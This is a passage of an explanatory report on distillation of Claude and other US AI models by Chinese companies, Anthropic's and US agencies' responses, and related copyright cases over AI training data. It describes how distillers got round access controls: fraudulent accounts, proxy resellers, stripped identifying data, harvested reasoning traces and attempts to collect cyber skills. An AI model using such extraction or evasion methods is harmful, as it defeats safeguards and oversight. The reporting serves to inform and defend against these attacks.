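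According to Anthropic, the three companies concentrated on Claude's strongest abilities, which were coding, using software tools and carrying out multi-step tasks. MiniMax made about four-fifths of the requests. DeepSeek made about 150,000, fewer than the 200,000 prompts that Chi and colleagues used in their academic experiment. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers against a list of criteria. It also asked for versions of politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thought DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to avoid such subjects.

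In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, of the "largest known distillation attack" on Anthropic's models. Uren (2026) described the letter in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, a column for the legal site Lawfare.

Much larger figures followed in September, when the US government also issued its own advisory on distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some requests to Claude without telling the customers who made them, and had kept exchanges for training. Moonshot's customers thought the answers came from its own model, Kimi. According to the report, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax had used a shell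 company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Not given | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Not given | Anthropic, February |
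| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | Letter of June, in Uren |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | Anthropic, September |
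| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Anthropic, September |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them together would count some exchanges twice. An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of the answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls this kind of data processing fairly harmless and says that most distillation consists of it. Anthropic's counts don't measure how much the companies' models improved as a result.

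### How strong is the evidence?

In February Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

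These are good reasons to suspect the companies, and the September evidence looks stronger. Alibaba used Claude to help build its own systems for developing models. SenseTime used it to write the software for distillation and to monitor training runs. A company that uses Claude for this work shows Anthropic its plans. Anthropic also described why Zhipu's staff switched from one American model to another, which is hard to know from traffic patterns alone.

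Outsiders still have to take most of this on trust. In its February post, Anthropic did not name the companies that corroborated its findings, publish the underlying records, give dates for the campaigns, or say how the 24,000 accounts were divided among the three companies. It also did not estimate how many of Claude's answers ended up in a finished model. Independent checking would be useful because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants the government to act against them.

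A good deal of the traffic also has no connection to distillation. Uren describes a grey market in which Chinese students, professors, programmers and hobbyists buy access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. Sellers can charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to model makers. Thousands of false accounts therefore show that people are evading the ban, but not that any particular company is distilling Claude.

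The accused companies' side is largely missing from the coverage. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a *Fortune* report published the day after the February post, contains no reply from any of the three, and Uren's column contains none from Alibaba. Lichtenberg noted that Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit. The claims had not been tested in court, where Anthropic would have had to produce its records and the companies could have disputed them.

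### The new defences

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic based this figure on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its previous level, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The count covers Claude's reasoning trace, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden, but not the ordinary answers that every customer receives. It also depends on Anthropic recognising the distillers, so the figure would improve if some of them found a method that Anthropic could not detect.

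Anthropic has a reason to focus on protecting its models' reasoning from distillation. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. The article doesn't give a score for the student before this training, so readers can't tell how much the summaries helped.

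Anthropic restricts who can retrieve or reuse Claude's reasoning, runs software that spots and blocks attempts to extract it, and discourages repeated attempts with tighter limits and charges for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

Anthropic's measures against distillation also affect legitimate customers. Some had to update their software, and Anthropic charges customers even for requests it blocks by mistake. It puts the rate of such mistakes below 0.1%, which could still mean hundreds in a million requests. Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue by blocking distillers. Distillers pay for what they use, whereas Anthropic paid authors nothing when it downloaded pirated copies of their books.

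### Putting the five questions to both

| Question | Anthropic and the books | The Chinese companies and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Was the material public or behind an account? | The books were on sale, and pirate sites offered free copies | Behind an account that Anthropic does not sell in China |
| Did the taker agree to terms or see a refusal? | No contract, but copyright reserves copying to the owner | Account holders accepted terms that forbid training rivals. A buyer of transcripts may have accepted nothing |
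| Was expression or behaviour copied? | Anthropic copied whole books, then trained on some of them | The companies copied answers to learn how Claude reasons and writes code |
| Does the result compete with its source? | Unsettled: the authors kept their claims about Claude's output | Yes, directly |
| Who can enforce a refusal? | The owners, through a lawsuit with fixed damages per work | Anthropic, by blocking requests and closing accounts |

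Alsup's distinction between using material and acquiring it applies well to the second column. If training on a novel is fair use, training on Claude's answers should be at least as easy to defend, because probably nobody owns the copyright in them. Paying with stolen cards is no more defensible than downloading from a pirate site. On this view, Anthropic has a sound complaint about the accounts but a weak one about distillation.

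Answers that a rival bought under its own name would be the closest counterpart to the books that Anthropic bought and scanned. Alsup held that Anthropic could train on a purchased book without asking the author. Anthropic's terms deny that freedom to anyone who buys its answers. The company relies on a contract, whereas a reader who buys a novel in a shop signs nothing. Still, Anthropic claims a power over buyers that Alsup's reading of copyright law did not give authors.

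The authors could not see what Anthropic had done with their books and needed a lawsuit to establish the full scale of the downloading. The damages available under the law were then large enough to force a settlement. Anthropic, by contrast, can see every request and act within hours, but in court it would have to rely on a contract clause that judges may not enforce, and the companies it accuses are based in China.

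### Do Anthropic's reasons justify the refusal?

Commentators noticed the resemblance immediately. One wrote on Reddit, "How the turn tables," a joke from the television comedy *The Office*. Lichtenberg compared the accusations with the book settlement and a separate case over Anthropic's scraping of Reddit.

The reply is partly fair. Anthropic obtained books in a way their owners had not allowed, although it could have bought them, and it paid only when it faced a trial. But according to the September report, the proxy services used stolen credit cards and API keys stolen from legitimate customers, which harms people outside the dispute. Anthropic's own piracy doesn't make that acceptable. Fraud doesn't explain the whole refusal, though. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign without authorisation, and says that fraud "typically" makes it possible.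 It also lists SenseTime for buying transcripts, which need not have involved lying to Anthropic. The people whose conversations the sellers recorded have more reason to complain about that trade than Anthropic does.

The regional ban is harder to judge. Anthropic could have bought the books, but a Chinese company could not have opened an account honestly. This explains the false accounts but doesn't excuse them, because a seller may refuse a customer. It does mean that some of the "fraud" is only hiding a location, which hobbyists do as well as rival companies.

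Anthropic ties the ban to US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. It argues that distillation undermines the controls by giving Chinese companies another way to catch up, so rapid Chinese progress does not prove that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, which is a further reason to restrict them. The argument is plausible but hard to disprove, because Anthropic could attribute slow Chinese progress to the controls and fast progress to copying. Uren doubted that Washington would do much, citing a Reuters report that the government had held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

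Anthropic's most distinctive objection to distillation is that distilled models lose Claude's safeguards. In February it thought the safeguards were unlikely to survive, and by September it said flatly that they do not transfer. There are good reasons to think so. Some of the safeguards are separate software on Anthropic's servers and checks on customers' accounts, and a model trained on Claude's answers gets neither. Someone who collects Claude's solutions to coding problems will collect few examples of it refusing dangerous requests.

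Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task. The September report gives no figures for the finding, but it describes a case where a safeguard made copying harder. Zhipu tried to collect the cyber skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of Fable's protections, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company. Anthropic wants other developers to adopt similar defences because Zhipu could still switch to other models.

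The safeguards argument is an objection to releasing powerful models without protection, and it applies equally to a model that a company trained entirely on its own data. A distiller could also add its own safeguards. If safety were the main purpose of the ban, Anthropic could allow distillation by customers who agreed to test and protect the resulting model. The clause in its 2024 consumer terms depends on whether a product competes with Anthropic's services, so it would cover even a rival with excellent safeguards.

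## OpenAI and the US government: a defence of training and a warning against distillation

The US government took OpenAI's side twice in early September 2026. On 1 September the Justice Department told a New York court that training on newspaper articles without permission is fair use. On 8 September three security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models' answers without permission. OpenAI had asked the government for help on both.

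### OpenAI's requests

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a policy protecting training on copyrighted works as fair use. According to TechSpot, it argued that its models extract patterns from those works and do not reproduce them for the public. It also argued that American companies would lose the race with China if Chinese developers could use data that American companies could not.

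In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models for distillation. It said they had also got round its access restrictions by using third-party routers that disguised where the requests came from. Just Security, a law and national security site, quotes the disclosure.

The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4, from Michael Kratsios, who heads its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate and work with them on defences, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He also said the administration would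 explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. A column on Lawfare called the promised actions underwhelming.

Kratsios thought that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable that carried a global warning, TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported.

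### The Justice Department's defence of training

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. According to its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the newspaper had spent months trying to negotiate fair value for its articles. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a page the company keeps up to date, says OpenAI was negotiating in good faith and learned of the lawsuit by reading the *Times*. Judge Sidney Stein now handles the case together with suits by other news publishers and by book authors.

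The US Department of Justice's 19-page *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) appeared to be the government's first intervention in the copyright cases over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). Judge Stein does not have to follow the statement.

The Department divided the making of a chatbot into three stages: collecting text, training on it and answering users. It wrote that each stage may raise its own copyright questions, and it addressed only training. It did not defend how OpenAI had obtained the articles, and it accepted that an answer reproducing an article might not be fair use.

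On training, the Department mainly argued that OpenAI's purpose differs from that of the articles it copies. Articles inform or entertain readers, whereas OpenAI copies them so that a model can learn statistical patterns in writing, including vocabulary, syntax and knowledge. The Department compared this with *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy existing code because this let programmers use familiar skills on a new smartphone system.

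The second half of the statement, which The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces in full, is mostly about the market for the articles. The Department argued that training cannot replace an article for any reader because it shows nothing to the public. It also argued that if ChatGPT later writes something that competes with the *Times* without copying its wording, copyright law does not count the lost sales as harm.

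That put the Department at odds with Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) but thought developers would generally have to pay for training material because their models could flood the market with competing works. The Department replied with the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It wrote that, on Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published.

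The Department also argued that if developers had to buy licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, creating an "oligopoly" that subsidised old media companies. It said American developers would also fall behind foreign rivals who do not consistently respect US intellectual property.

The legal argument is stronger than the economic one. The Department gave no figures for the cost of licences and took no position on whether a licensing system was feasible, but it acknowledged that publishers already sell developers special access to material such as paywalled articles. The Didion comparison also leaves out the difference between a teenager with a typewriter and a company that copies millions of articles to build a product.

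Matthew Sag, a law professor who filed his own brief supporting fair use, found it notable that the Department reached its conclusion by separating training from what the model later writes. The publishers can object that OpenAI trains models in order to sell their answers, so a judge who considers training alone would ignore the reason for the copying. Kint (2026), who heads the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, accused the government and the developers of using fear of China to justify a radical change in fair use.

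### The advisory against six Chinese companies

A week later the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation. They alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They acknowledged that distillation is common in the industry, but objected to "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation on an industrial scale (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

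SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the allegations, company by company.

| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | What it allegedly used the answers for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | V3 and R1, including reasoning, legal tasks and software agents |
| Moonshot | Claude, GPT and Gemini | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
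| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agents in its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and agents in its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI, also known as Zhipu | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies said the companies hid the traffic by buying access through "transfer stations" (proxy services like those Anthropic had described), pooling accounts and stripping out data that could identify them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the system automatically switched to another route when a developer blocked one.

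Some of this evidence seems to come from the developers. The agencies reported that DeepSeek had asked models to narrate the reasoning behind their answers and that MiniMax had redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, both of which Anthropic had said in February. The agencies also cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The advisory may rest on intelligence as well, but its agreement with Anthropic on these points is not independent confirmation.

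Apart from variants of GPT-4, every model on SecureWorld's list of those that DeepSeek allegedly distilled came out after R1's release in January 2025, so it could have helped only with later versions. The agencies had stronger grounds for calling DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading, because DeepSeek itself had said that the figure covered only the final training run. But they did not estimate what the distilled data was worth.

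They were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference about awareness, not a finding that Beijing directed the companies. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

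The agencies recommended that developers watch for accounts that reach their maximum usage at once, compare behaviour across groups of accounts, and share what they learn with cloud companies and resellers. They also suggested secretly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, for example by making the reasoning shallower. They advised telling legitimate researchers about such changes but not the suspects, who would then look for another route.

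This would give developers a good deal of power. The Next Web observed that a customer whom the software wrongly flags would unknowingly pay for worse answers. A researcher would get the promised notice only if the developer recognised them as a researcher. SecureWorld noted that the agencies did not specify who would organise information-sharing between competitors or what legal protection the companies would have.

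An advisory carries no penalties. The Next Web wrote that such documents tend to appear shortly before governments discuss sanctions, but earlier in the year the US government had held back from blacklisting DeepSeek. Members of Congress have proposed legislation, including H.R. 8283 in the House and an October 2026 bill that calls for guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency.

### Can Washington hold both positions?

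In the Lawfare article *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) contrasted the two September documents. She wrote that Washington calls it fair use when American developers train on the world's writing, but a "malicious attack" when Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. She concluded that the government "can't have it both ways". She also mocked the Department's warning that copyright liability would give foreign adversaries an advantage.

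An argument for that conclusion needs four steps:

1. The government holds that a developer may copy whole works for training, because the model learns patterns from them and training does not republish them.
2. A distiller does the same with a model's answers.
3. No other difference between the two acts justifies treating them differently.
4. The government must therefore tolerate distillation or give up its defence of training.

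The first step is a fair summary of the Department's statement, though Klaassen goes a little further when she writes that, according to the Department, requiring licences for everything would make training impermissible. The Department wrote "impermissible without licensing", which is closer to a truism. The second step is accurate about the method, since both developers and distillers adjust a model until it predicts text that someone else produced. The argument is vulnerable at the third step, to which there are four main replies.

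An article in War on the Rocks, a national security site, argued that distillation is a legitimate technique and objected instead to the Chinese companies' systematic deception. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, reached a similar view on legal grounds. It argued that if every breach of a website's terms counted as theft, the word would have no limit, but that using false identities could support a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

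This reply removes much of the contradiction. The Department separated collecting text from training on it, and the government can use the same distinction to condemn fake accounts while accepting what a student model learns. But the distinction also applies to American developers. Alsup relied on it when he approved Anthropic's training and condemned its pirated library, and the publishers now accuse OpenAI of misusing an archive it received under licence. The reply also does not cover distillers who use their own names.

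**National security.** *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the American think tank IAPS, cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. The study, by researchers at the Georgetown centre that Toner heads, found that the military was seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models. IAPS adds that the companies presumably broke the terms knowingly, so developers cannot deter them without the government's help.

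A government may treat a rival power's suppliers differently from its own, so it has a reason to care who does the copying, but the copying is the same whoever does it. That gives OpenAI no reason to refuse an American start-up. The military would also find DeepSeek's models useful even if DeepSeek had trained them entirely on its own data. The War on the Rocks article accepted that stopping distillation would only slow Chinese progress, and gave examples of abilities that Chinese companies had developed themselves.

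The government could answer that its two documents concern different things. Fair use is a rule of copyright, and the agencies objected to the extraction of "proprietary functionalities and capabilities", which copyright does not protect. The two documents therefore do not formally contradict each other.

Copyright deliberately leaves functions and capabilities free so that others can build on them. The Department relied on that principle when it defended OpenAI for learning patterns from articles, and a distiller can rely on it too. IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices* concludes that the public interest supports protecting access and prosecuting unlawful conduct, but does not justify expanding intellectual property rights to benefit AI developers.

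**Substitution.** A chatbot trained on newspapers can translate a letter or fix a program, which a newspaper cannot do, whereas one trained on ChatGPT's answers does much the same work as ChatGPT. This is the best reply because it applies the Department's own test of whether the copy serves a new purpose. By that test, training on articles looks transformative and distillation mostly does not.

But the Department also wrote that competition counts only when the new work reproduces protected expression. A student model that answers in its own words would pass that part of the test, just as Didion could sell novels to Hemingway's readers. The Department's worry about oligopoly also supports allowing distillation. It feared that licence fees would leave training to companies with enough capital, and a ban on distillation similarly makes newcomers pay for work that the leading developers have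 already done.

### A rival trained on Westlaw

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* tests whether it matters that the copier is building a competitor. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. American court decisions are free to copy, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, each a short summary of a point of law from a decision.

Ross, a start-up, wanted to sell a search tool that found relevant court decisions when a lawyer typed in a question. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from another company, LegalEase, whose lawyers had used the headnotes to write legal questions with good and bad answers. Ross trained its tool on those memos. The finished tool showed users court decisions but no headnotes.

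In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use. Ross had copied to make it easier to build a competing product, and the copying could have harmed a potential market for AI training data. Bibas noted that Ross's tool was not generative AI, the kind that writes new text.

Ross appealed and pointed the court to the Justice Department's statement in the OpenAI case. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). On 29 September the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters, becoming the first American appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use (Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*).

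Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and that Ross's use of them was not fair use because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them for a highly similar purpose.

Reactions were predictable. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the court had misunderstood merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That objection matters for headnotes, which restate a judge's point in a sentence or two, but much less for novels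 or news features.

The ruling supports the developers' intuition that taking a company's work is worse when the aim is to build its replacement. If the six Chinese companies had copied protected material, their case would closely resemble Ross's. Both trained on a competitor's product to do the same job. Ross also got its material through an intermediary, as companies that buy transcripts do.

But Thomson Reuters won because human editors had written the headnotes. A developer probably has no copyright in its model's answers, so a distiller would not need a fair use defence.

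The ruling could also hurt OpenAI. If building a competitor counts against fair use, the *Times* will argue that ChatGPT competes with it, because people now ask ChatGPT for news they used to read in a newspaper. OpenAI can answer that Ross's tool had a single purpose, nearly the same as Westlaw's, whereas ChatGPT has many. The Third Circuit's decisions do not bind Stein, whose court is in New York.

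| Question | OpenAI and the *Times* | Ross and Westlaw | The six companies and American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the material public or behind an account? | Mostly on the web, some behind a paywall, and one licensed archive | Behind a subscription | Behind accounts with regional restrictions |
| Did the taker agree to terms or see a refusal? | The archive's licence excluded commercial use, according to the publishers | Thomson Reuters had refused a licence | The terms forbade training competing models |
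| Was expression or behaviour copied? | OpenAI copied whole articles to learn patterns | Ross trained on memos that drew on the headnotes | The companies copied answers to learn skills |
| Does the result compete with its source? | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Who can enforce a refusal? | The publishers, through a lawsuit begun in 2023 | Thomson Reuters, through a lawsuit begun in 2020 | The developers, by blocking accounts, with support from three agencies |

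### Where the *Times* case stands

OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked Stein on 4 September to decide central issues without a trial. According to a comparison of the filings by PPC Land, a site that covers digital advertising, the publishers' claims cover more than 10.8 million articles, about six million of them from the *Times*. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts think it trained on only 6.3 million.

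OpenAI's strongest evidence is that ChatGPT rarely repeats articles. Its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations, and the *Times*'s experts found almost the same rate. The publishers' experts also used more than 250 million prompts to try to extract articles. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. These figures do not show whether OpenAI was entitled to copy the articles in the first place.

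The publishers' evidence about how OpenAI collected its data is more awkward for the company. They say OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, an archive of more than 1.8 million articles published between 1987 and 2007, from an organisation that distributes language data to researchers. The licence allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development in linguistics. If OpenAI used the archive for its commercial models, it ignored a condition on which it had accepted the material, which its own terms forbid customers to do with ChatGPT's answers.

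The two sides also disagree about Browse, the feature that lets ChatGPT fetch web pages to answer a question. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its browsing program would obey robots.txt. *Times* employees discussed the announcement within days, but the newspaper did not fully block the program until April 2024. OpenAI argues that publishers gave implied permission for any copies it made before they blocked it. When the material is its own, OpenAI states its refusal explicitly in its terms.

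OpenAI and the publishers disagree about whether ChatGPT has reduced the publishers' readership. OpenAI's economist found that people who took up ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites less, and OpenAI points out that the *Times*'s revenue has grown. The publishers cite figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, showing that by June 2025 OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back to a site, compared with 18 for Google. They also calculate that someone could generate a million short news-style articles through OpenAI's API for about $6,800. Much of the publishers' other evidence on lost traffic is still under seal.

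The *Times* wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the New York appeals court rather than the recent California rulings on AI training, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Each side answered the other's motion on 23 October. The publishers rejected both fair use and the implied permission, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI again relied on transformation and the 24 reproductions.

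Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI had just published extracts from 20 supporting briefs, including the Justice Department's. OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and had asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Wikimedia thought training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. A ruling along those lines would let OpenAI train on the *Times*'s old articles but require it to negotiate over current ones.

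## Reddit: from open pages to paid licences

Reddit is a website where people discuss almost anything in forums called subreddits and vote each other's posts up or down. Until 2023 anyone could collect the posts at little or no cost. When OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019, it gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept only those whose links had at least three upvotes. Reddit now sells its archive to AI companies and sues others for taking its posts without paying. In October 2026 it announced a plan to put most of its content behind a login.

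### Closing the free routes

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Reddit announced that heavy users of its API would have to pay. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, did not want large AI companies to keep getting the data for free. The charges, which began in July, also applied to the independent apps that many people used to read Reddit. Several of those apps shut down, and thousands of subreddits closed for days in protest.

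Google signed a licence with Reddit in February 2024, for roughly $60 million a year according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*. OpenAI signed one in May, but OpenAI and Reddit did not publish the price. In June Reddit rewrote its robots.txt file to refuse crawlers whose owners had no agreement with it.

Reddit earns much less from licences than from advertising. In the third quarter of 2025, $36 million of its $585 million in revenue was "other revenue", which is mainly AI licences, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here's What I Got Epically Wrong About Reddit* (2025). Other revenue had grown 7% in a year, while advertising revenue had grown 74%.

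### What robots.txt can and cannot do

A licence is only worth buying if the buyer cannot get the same pages free, and in 2024 Reddit relied on its robots.txt file to prevent free copying. Website owners have used these files since 1995, mostly to keep search engines from overloading their servers or collecting useless pages. Each rule names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. A site owner who writes `User-agent: GPTBot` followed by `Disallow: /` is asking OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site. An asterisk in place of the name applies the rule to every crawler.

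A website owner who wants to block a particular AI crawler has to know its name. *Consent in Crisis*, an audit by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, found that 4.5% of websites barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic says it does not use, but did not bar ClaudeBot, which it does use.

The file is also a poor way to say what a crawler may do with a page. An owner can allow search engines but refuse AI training only if the company uses a different name for each purpose. OpenAI has one name for its training crawler and another for the program that fetches pages to answer a user's question. A new rule also doesn't affect existing copies. If a site bars GPTBot but not Common Crawl, OpenAI can still get the site's pages from Common Crawl's archive.

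Above all, a crawler can ignore the file. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In December 2025, Judge Stein, who is hearing the *New York Times* case, ruled that ignoring the file does not break this rule (Sookman 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*).

Newer schemes fix some of these problems. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a group to agree on a vocabulary that would let owners refuse a use, such as training, instead of naming the crawlers to block. Longpre and colleagues had called for something similar. Really Simple Licensing, which Reddit and several publishers launched the same year, lets a site state its licence terms and prices in a form that crawlers can read. Crawlers can ignore both as easily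 as robots.txt. Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors, so its "pay per crawl" can withhold a page until the crawler's owner pays, provided Cloudflare recognises the crawler.

### An audit of 14,000 websites

Longpre and colleagues studied how quickly website owners had begun to refuse. They took the 2,000 websites that supplied the most tokens to each of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three free training sets built from Common Crawl. Merging the lists left 3,950 sites, to which they added 10,000 chosen at random from the ten million that appear in all three.

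Paid annotators labelled the large sites and 2,000 of the random ones by hand, noting features such as paywalls and advertisements. The researchers then used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, to recover monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one of a list of AI developers and archives from the whole site.

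The restricted share of tokens in the three sets rose from about 1% around the middle of 2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the set, and among the largest news sites it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The sharp rise began just after OpenAI and Google published names that site owners could use to refuse AI training.

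Owners did not refuse everyone equally. The table covers the largest sites in C4.

| Whose crawler | Tokens on sites that barred it completely | How often a site barred it, if it barred another on the list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 91.5% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 83.4% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 83.4% |
| Google, for AI | 9.8% | 72.0% |
| Cohere | 4.9% | 52.3% |
| Meta | 4.1% | 52.2% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% | 32.3% |
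| Google, for search | 1.0% | 17.1% |

A site that barred only OpenAI counted as restricted, so the headline figures overstate what any single developer lost. They also leave out partial bans and terms of service, and so understate the owners' objections. Between 45% and 55% of all tokens came from sites whose terms restricted how people could use the data, though most crawlers ignore terms.

A "restricted" token is one that a crawler that follows websites' rules could not collect again today. The text itself is still in C4, which comes from an April 2019 crawl and which anyone can still download.

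The researchers forecast that by April 2025 owners would close another 2 to 4 percentage points of the full sets and 7 to 11 points of the largest sites. Their data end two months before Reddit changed its robots.txt, so the figures do not include one of the best-known refusals.

### The suit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025 for scraping posts to train Claude. Reddit says Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times after the company had publicly said they had stopped.

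Reddit sued Anthropic on five claims under California law, none of them for copyright infringement. It accused Anthropic of breaking its user agreement, burdening its servers (which the law calls trespass to chattels) and interfering with its contracts with its users, and of unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Reddit's users own most of what they write, and Reddit, like X, has only a licence to it. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, thought Reddit wanted to avoid a copyright fight because such claims are "harder to prove", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*.

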